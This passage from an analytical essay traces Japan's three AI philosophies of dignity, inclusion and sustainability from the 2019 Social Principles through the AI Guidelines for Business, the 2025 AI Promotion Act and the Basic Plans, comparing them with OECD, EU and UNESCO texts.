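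The OECD also partly separates inclusion from non-discrimination. It treats the inclusion of underrepresented groups as one of the benefits to seek from AI, and non-discrimination as something that those who build and run AI must respect. Under UNESCO's value "Ensuring diversity and inclusiveness", nobody should restrict people's lifestyle choices, including whether to use AI. The second Japanese philosophy could support the same freedom, since some people may be happier without AI, but its paragraph presents AI only as a means to happiness.

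### Sustainability and growth

The Japanese text uses two words for sustainability. The usual one is 持続可能性 (*jizoku kanōsei*, "the possibility of continuing"), which shares its wording with the Japanese name for the Sustainable Development Goals. The heading of the third philosophy uses the shorter 持続性 (*jizokusei*, "the quality of lasting"), which is less closely tied to the environment and could describe a company or a pension scheme. The difference is slight, especially as the heading also gives "Sustainability" in English, but the shorter word suits a paragraph that opens with new businesses.

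The UN also treats growth as part of sustainability. Its 17 goals include economic growth and decent work as well as reduced inequality and action on climate change, and the Japanese paragraph on sustainability touches on all of these areas. The consultation draft presented AI as a key to all 17 goals. A commenter pointed out that the rest of the document did not deal with all of them, so officials removed the number.

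The EU guidelines differ more clearly on the environment. The Japanese philosophy concerns only what AI can do for the environment. The EU requirement on "Societal and environmental well-being" likewise encourages research on AI for the UN goals, but it also calls for AI systems that are themselves ecologically responsible, and it treats the environment and "other sentient beings" as stakeholders in how people build and use them. UNESCO makes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems a separate value and calls for a smaller carbon footprint from AI. The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability when it revised its principles in 2024.

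Takeda, the drafting council's member from Hitachi, had doubts about this focus on people. At a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018, he repeated the argument that putting humans at the centre had caused so much damage to their surroundings. He proposed replacing "human-centered" with "human-oriented", to describe a society that serves all human beings, "especially" future ones. He reported the speech to the council in February, but the title remained "human-centric".

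The OECD's first principle is the closest parallel to chapter 2 as a whole, and Habuka also compared the two. Its list of hoped-for benefits includes greater human capabilities and creativity, inclusion, less inequality and protection of the natural environment. The Japanese chapter includes all of these too, although it puts part of what the OECD calls well-being under dignity. Sudo and another member of the council, Susumu Hirano, sat on the OECD's expert group while both texts were being prepared. Ideas from either text could have influenced the other, and the similarity does not show which way the influence ran.

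### How distinctive the three are

Officials who compared the Japanese and EU drafts in February 2019 found their principles largely the same. They identified two of Japan's seven principles, fair competition and innovation, as original to Japan, but did not describe the three philosophies that way.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, analysed 84 documents from around the world and found agreement forming around transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, although the documents interpreted these differently. Most of these have counterparts in the seven Japanese principles. Dignity appeared in only 13 of the documents and sustainability in 14, so Japan's choice of these two as top-level values was less common than its principles, but not unique. The South Korean guidelines listed by the Victorian Law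 Reform Commission also begin with respect for human dignity, and include diversity and the public good among their requirements.

Arguments that Japan's approach is distinctive usually concern how people relate to machines. Danit Gal's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2020) compares South Korea, China and Japan on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as a partner, with South Korea near the tool end and Japan near the partner end.

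Other Japanese documents support this view. The communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines expressed the hope that humans would "live together" (共生, *kyōsei*) with AI networks. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's association of AI researchers, went further the same year. Its ethical guidelines require AI to be able to follow the same ethics as the association's members if it is to become a member of society or something similar.

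Nakagawa made a related argument against the clause on human intervention that the council removed. He thought Europeans still saw AI as a tool that people could fully control, whereas the Japanese idea was to work with it towards a good result. Hori opposed the clause for a more practical reason, which was that AI often avoided collisions better than human pilots did.

The philosophies give this view little support. The dignity paragraph calls for people to master AI "as a tool", and the diversity paragraph also describes AI as a tool in the Japanese version, but not in the English. Gal and Nakagawa saw the greatest difference between Japan and elsewhere on this question, yet chapter 2 is closer to the position Nakagawa attributed to Europe.

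## Where the three philosophies reappear and where they do not

Since 2019 Japan's ministries have repeated the three philosophies in guidelines, national plans and a white paper, usually with little change. The main exception is the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has its own list of "basic philosophies" and omits all three.

The government's AI Strategy of June 2019 shortened the three philosophies to respect for people, diversity and sustainability, and presented them as the ideals behind its targets. In August the communications ministry's expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published the AI Utilization Guidelines, *AI利活用ガイドライン* (2019). The panel cited the Social Principles but wrote seven basic philosophies of its own.

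The panel's first three philosophies resemble the originals. The one on dignity now adds individual autonomy, in a society where people live together with AI networks. The one on inclusion still covers people with diverse backgrounds, values and ways of thinking, but no longer mentions the pursuit of happiness. The one on sustainability is about achieving a sustainable society by using AI to solve problems, and does not mention new businesses. The other four concern how to govern AI, including by balancing benefits against risks and sharing non-binding guidance with other countries.

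Dignity and autonomy also became one of the panel's ten principles for users of AI. A footnote suggests that a company can respect dignity by recognising that people and AI differ in nature and that AI is there to support human activity. The panel also restored human intervention, which the drafting council had removed from the Social Principles. Where necessary and possible, a business should have a person decide whether and how to act on an AI system's judgement.

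The economy ministry's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (version 1.1, January 2022) were about putting existing principles into practice, as the title indicates. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a newer expert body, called for "guardrails" against the risks of AI, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a presentation by economy ministry official Yusuke Iino (飯野, 2024). The ministries responded with new guidance for companies. The three philosophies did not change, even if the drafting council discussed revising them between 2021 and 2023, and later plans still cite the Social Principles by their original date.

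### The AI Guidelines for Business

In 2024 the two ministries merged their guidelines, along with the communications ministry's 2017 draft for AI developers, into the AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン, *AI jigyōsha gaidorain*). Version 1.0 came out on 19 April 2024, version 1.01 on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. Version 1.2 is dated 31 March 2026. It was still the latest version in August 2026, according to *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI legislation"), a newsletter by the law firm network One Asia Lawyers Group (2026).

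The guidelines are for businesses, including public bodies, that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their work. The ministries' official translation, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026), calls the basic philosophies the "why", the guiding principles the "what", and an appendix of practical measures the "how".

The Japanese original, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), repeats the three paragraphs of 2019 almost word for word. The headings are as follows.

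| Heading in 2019 | Heading in version 1.2 | Official English of version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 人間の尊厳が尊重される社会 | The same | "A society that has respect for human dignity" |
| 多様な背景を持つ人々が多様な幸せを追求できる社会 | The same | "A society where people with diverse backgrounds can pursue their own well-being" |
| 持続性ある社会 | 持続可能な社会 | "A sustainable society" |

The third heading now uses the word more closely tied to the environment, but the paragraph beneath it keeps the older wording (持続性のある社会) and still begins with new businesses. The ministries probably just preferred the more common term.

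The English changed more than the Japanese, mostly for the better. The new translation describes AI as "a public asset of humans", which restores the idea that AI itself is the shared good. It says that people "take full advantage of AI as a tool", which recovers some of the contrast between mastery and dependence. It also says that AI "can be" an effective tool for inclusion, where the 2019 translation had "powerful enough". But it still translates rewarding work as "challenging" and a materially rich life as "physically" rich.

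The ministries added a comment that these ideas do not change, however far the technology advances, and that both Japanese and international frameworks should respect them. This is a bold claim for a document they expect to keep updating. It means they intend to adapt the principles and practical measures but not the purpose.

### From seven principles to ten

Ten common guiding principles (共通の指針, *kyōtsū no shishin*) come under the philosophies. The ministries wrote them by reworking the seven principles of 2019, taking account of foreign texts such as the OECD's AI principles. To get from seven to ten, they split the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three and added safety.

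| Principle in 2019 | Principle in the AI Guidelines for Business | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 1. Human-centric | Each business |
| None | 2. Safety | Each business |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | 3. Fairness; 6. Transparency; 7. Accountability | Each business |
| Privacy protection | 4. Privacy protection | Each business |
| Ensuring security | 5. Ensuring security | Each business |
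| Education and literacy | 8. Education and literacy | Businesses together with society |
| Fair competition | 9. Ensuring fair competition | Businesses together with society |
| Innovation | 10. Innovation | Businesses together with society |

The new principle fills the gap that Fukuoka noticed in 2018. Under it, businesses should make sure their AI does not endanger anyone's life, body or property, and should also avoid harm to people's minds and the environment.

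The communications ministry's 2026 white paper divides the ten principles into seven for individual businesses and three for cooperation with society. The first group consists of four of the seven 2019 principles, one of which was split into three, plus the added principle of safety. The other three 2019 principles became the second group.

### What the philosophies ask of a company

A company does not have to do anything separate to comply with the philosophies, which apply to it mainly through the human-centric principle. The two ministries treat that principle as the basis for all the others. Three of its six parts name dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, and a fourth addresses the dignity paragraph's warning about dependence and control.

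| Philosophy | What a business should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Respect dignity and individual autonomy, avoid manipulation and guard against over-dependence | Consider possible harm before using AI to profile people; train staff in AI's weaknesses |
| Diversity and inclusion | Help people with little access to information or technology to benefit from AI | Universal design, accessible services, teaching and follow-up |
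| Sustainability | Consider effects on the global environment throughout a system's life | Lighter models; a choice of model that suits the task |

The requests about dignity are the most specific. Businesses should not develop, provide or use AI meant to improperly manipulate people's decisions or emotions, or AI that relies on subliminal influence. They should take special care with AI output that could affect an election.

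On dependence, the ministries warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. A footnote mentions a proposed remedy, which is for people to work out their own reasons for agreeing with an AI system's assessment before they approve it. In the invented care home, a carer who answers an alert would look at Mrs Mori and decide whether she needs help before considering walking her back to bed. The home counts as a business user of AI and should try to spare Mrs Mori unintended disadvantages. She is a "non-business user", so the guidelines give her no tasks.

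The guidelines go beyond the original philosophy of sustainability, because companies should now consider how their own AI affects the environment. The economic side of sustainability reappears in the principles on competition and innovation, under which businesses should help maintain growth.

Companies decide for themselves what precautions to take. The ministries advise them to match those precautions to the size of the risk, and allow for limited resources. This is sensible for a small firm with one chatbot, but it also lets a large firm decide that accessibility costs too much.

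### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the whole Act was in force by September. In the Japanese text, Article 3 is headed 基本理念 (*kihon rinen*), the same term as chapter 2 of the Social Principles. The official English version, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), translates this as "Basic Principles", so an English reader would not notice that the two texts share a term.

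An early outline of the bill by Japan's Cabinet Office contained four basic philosophies:

- keeping the ability to research and develop AI in Japan, and making its AI industry more competitive internationally
- coordinating work on AI from basic research through to everyday use
- ensuring that people develop and use AI transparently and properly
- cooperating internationally, with Japan taking a leading role

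The enacted article keeps all four and adds reasons: Japan needs its own research capability partly because AI matters for national security, and transparency is necessary because improper development or use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. Another paragraph incorporates principles from two older laws, one on science and innovation and one on the digital society. The science law mentions global warming among the problems that research should address, and the digital law calls for narrower gaps in access to technology. The Act therefore includes related ideas indirectly, but it never uses the words dignity, inclusion or sustainability.

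The 2019 philosophies describe a society worth having, while those in the Act describe how the country should promote a technology. In a one-page summary, Japan's Cabinet Office justified the law by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people felt uneasy about it. Under Article 7, businesses should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government measures. The Act contains no warning against depending on AI too much.

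### How the three return under the Act

The Act requires the government to issue guidance on the proper development and use of AI and to adopt an AI Basic Plan, and the Social Principles reappear in both.

The government issued the guidance on 19 December 2025. Citing the 2019 Social Principles, it lists ten elements for everyone to consider, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. These cover the same subjects as the ten principles for business, from human-centredness to innovation. The three philosophies are not on the list, so readers have to consult the Social Principles to find them.

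The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan four days later. In the preceding draft, Japan's Cabinet Office said the country would uphold a human-centred AI society that respects "the dignity of the individual". That phrase is the constitution's term rather than the philosophy's. The Cabinet Office also said that the reason for pursuing innovation and managing risk together was to realise the ideals of the Social Principles.

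Other parts of the draft develop the three philosophies without naming them as a set. On dignity, it calls for an environment in which people develop "human strength" (人間力, *ningenryoku*), including creativity, judgement and communication, rather than depend on AI or let it replace them. On inclusion, it promises growth that benefits everyone and an AI society that leaves nobody behind. On sustainability, it describes AI as indispensable to the world's sustainable development, and also lists a growing environmental burden among AI's risks.

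The cabinet replaced this plan on 14 July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026, provisional English translation) again includes individual dignity and cites the Social Principles. It mentions diversity and inclusion in connection with a plan for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, whatever their age or region. This goal is narrower than letting people pursue different kinds of happiness, and it does little for people who would be happier without AI.

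The second plan also challenges the idea of AI as a tool. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, AI is changing from a tool that supports people's work into something that can make and carry out decisions for organisations and society. The plan proposes a society in which "humans and AI collaborate", with an appropriate division of roles. This is closer to the view that Nakagawa called Japanese in 2018 than to the description of people mastering AI as a tool.

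The two ideas are compatible if people keep control of the important decisions. The plan proposes to study what people should remain responsible for, so it has not yet settled how far their control should extend. The AI Guidelines for Business define AI agents as systems that act autonomously towards a goal, but also call for people to use AI as a tool.

In both plans, the three philosophies are conditions on a programme with other aims. The second plan's subtitle includes the phrases "A Stronger Nation" and "Greater Prosperity", and much of the plan concerns investment, computing power and industrial strategy.

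### Use, and the argument over soft law

The clearest recent restatement of the three philosophies is in the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, which quotes their headings and points to the AI Guidelines for Business as the way to realise them. The ministry adds that trustworthy AI needs people who can trust it appropriately, without believing it blindly or rejecting it. This helps explain the dignity philosophy by suggesting what mastering AI might involve. But the ministry co-wrote the guidelines, so its restatement does not show that anyone else uses the philosophies.

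Companies have at least written their own principles, as the fourth layer of the Social Principles asked. The communications ministry's panel noted in 2019 that a growing number were doing so. In February 2026 the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association published a collection of its members' work on AI ethics, *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組*. Its introduction says AI is expected to contribute greatly to Society 5.0, and warns that biased data can lead to unjust discrimination. These points overlap with the philosophies, especially on inclusion, but companies could have taken the same concerns from foreign guidelines.

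A related voluntary scheme gives some idea of how many companies respond to non-binding rules. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023, invites developers of advanced AI to report publicly on how they follow its code of conduct. The two ministries say that 25 organisations, including nine Japanese companies, had done so by March 2026. Nine is a respectable number because few Japanese companies build such systems, but it doesn't show how the many businesses that only use AI respond to non-binding rules.

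Critics of soft law (official guidance without legal force) can point out that a company loses no legal right by ignoring the philosophies. The AI Promotion Act has no penalties either. In the European Union, by contrast, a company that breaks the AI Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wright's objection to Japan's AI ethics also applies, because attractive values are more likely to conceal existing inequalities if nobody has to act on them.

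MIC and METI reply that AI changes faster than laws can be written, and that detailed rules could hold back innovation. They prefer to set goals and let businesses decide how to meet them, and they warn that a company may lose business if the public considers its efforts inadequate. The guidelines' history partly supports this approach. The ministries revised the guidelines three times in two years and added material on AI agents and robots, without having to reopen the debate about values. But the same flexibility allowed the second Basic Plan to cite the Social Principles in support of a programme for national strength.

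One Asia Lawyers Group argues that companies still face risks even though the Act has no penalties. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and gives companies guidance and advice. Press reports suggest it may also name the companies involved. Committees in both houses of the Diet have asked the government to consider binding rules, stricter for greater risks, if existing laws and guidelines can't deal with new dangers.

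This pressure is stronger for some philosophies than for others. Using AI to control people's behaviour could well infringe their rights and lead to an investigation. If speech recognition fails for elderly dialect speakers, the government would find it harder to call that an infringement.
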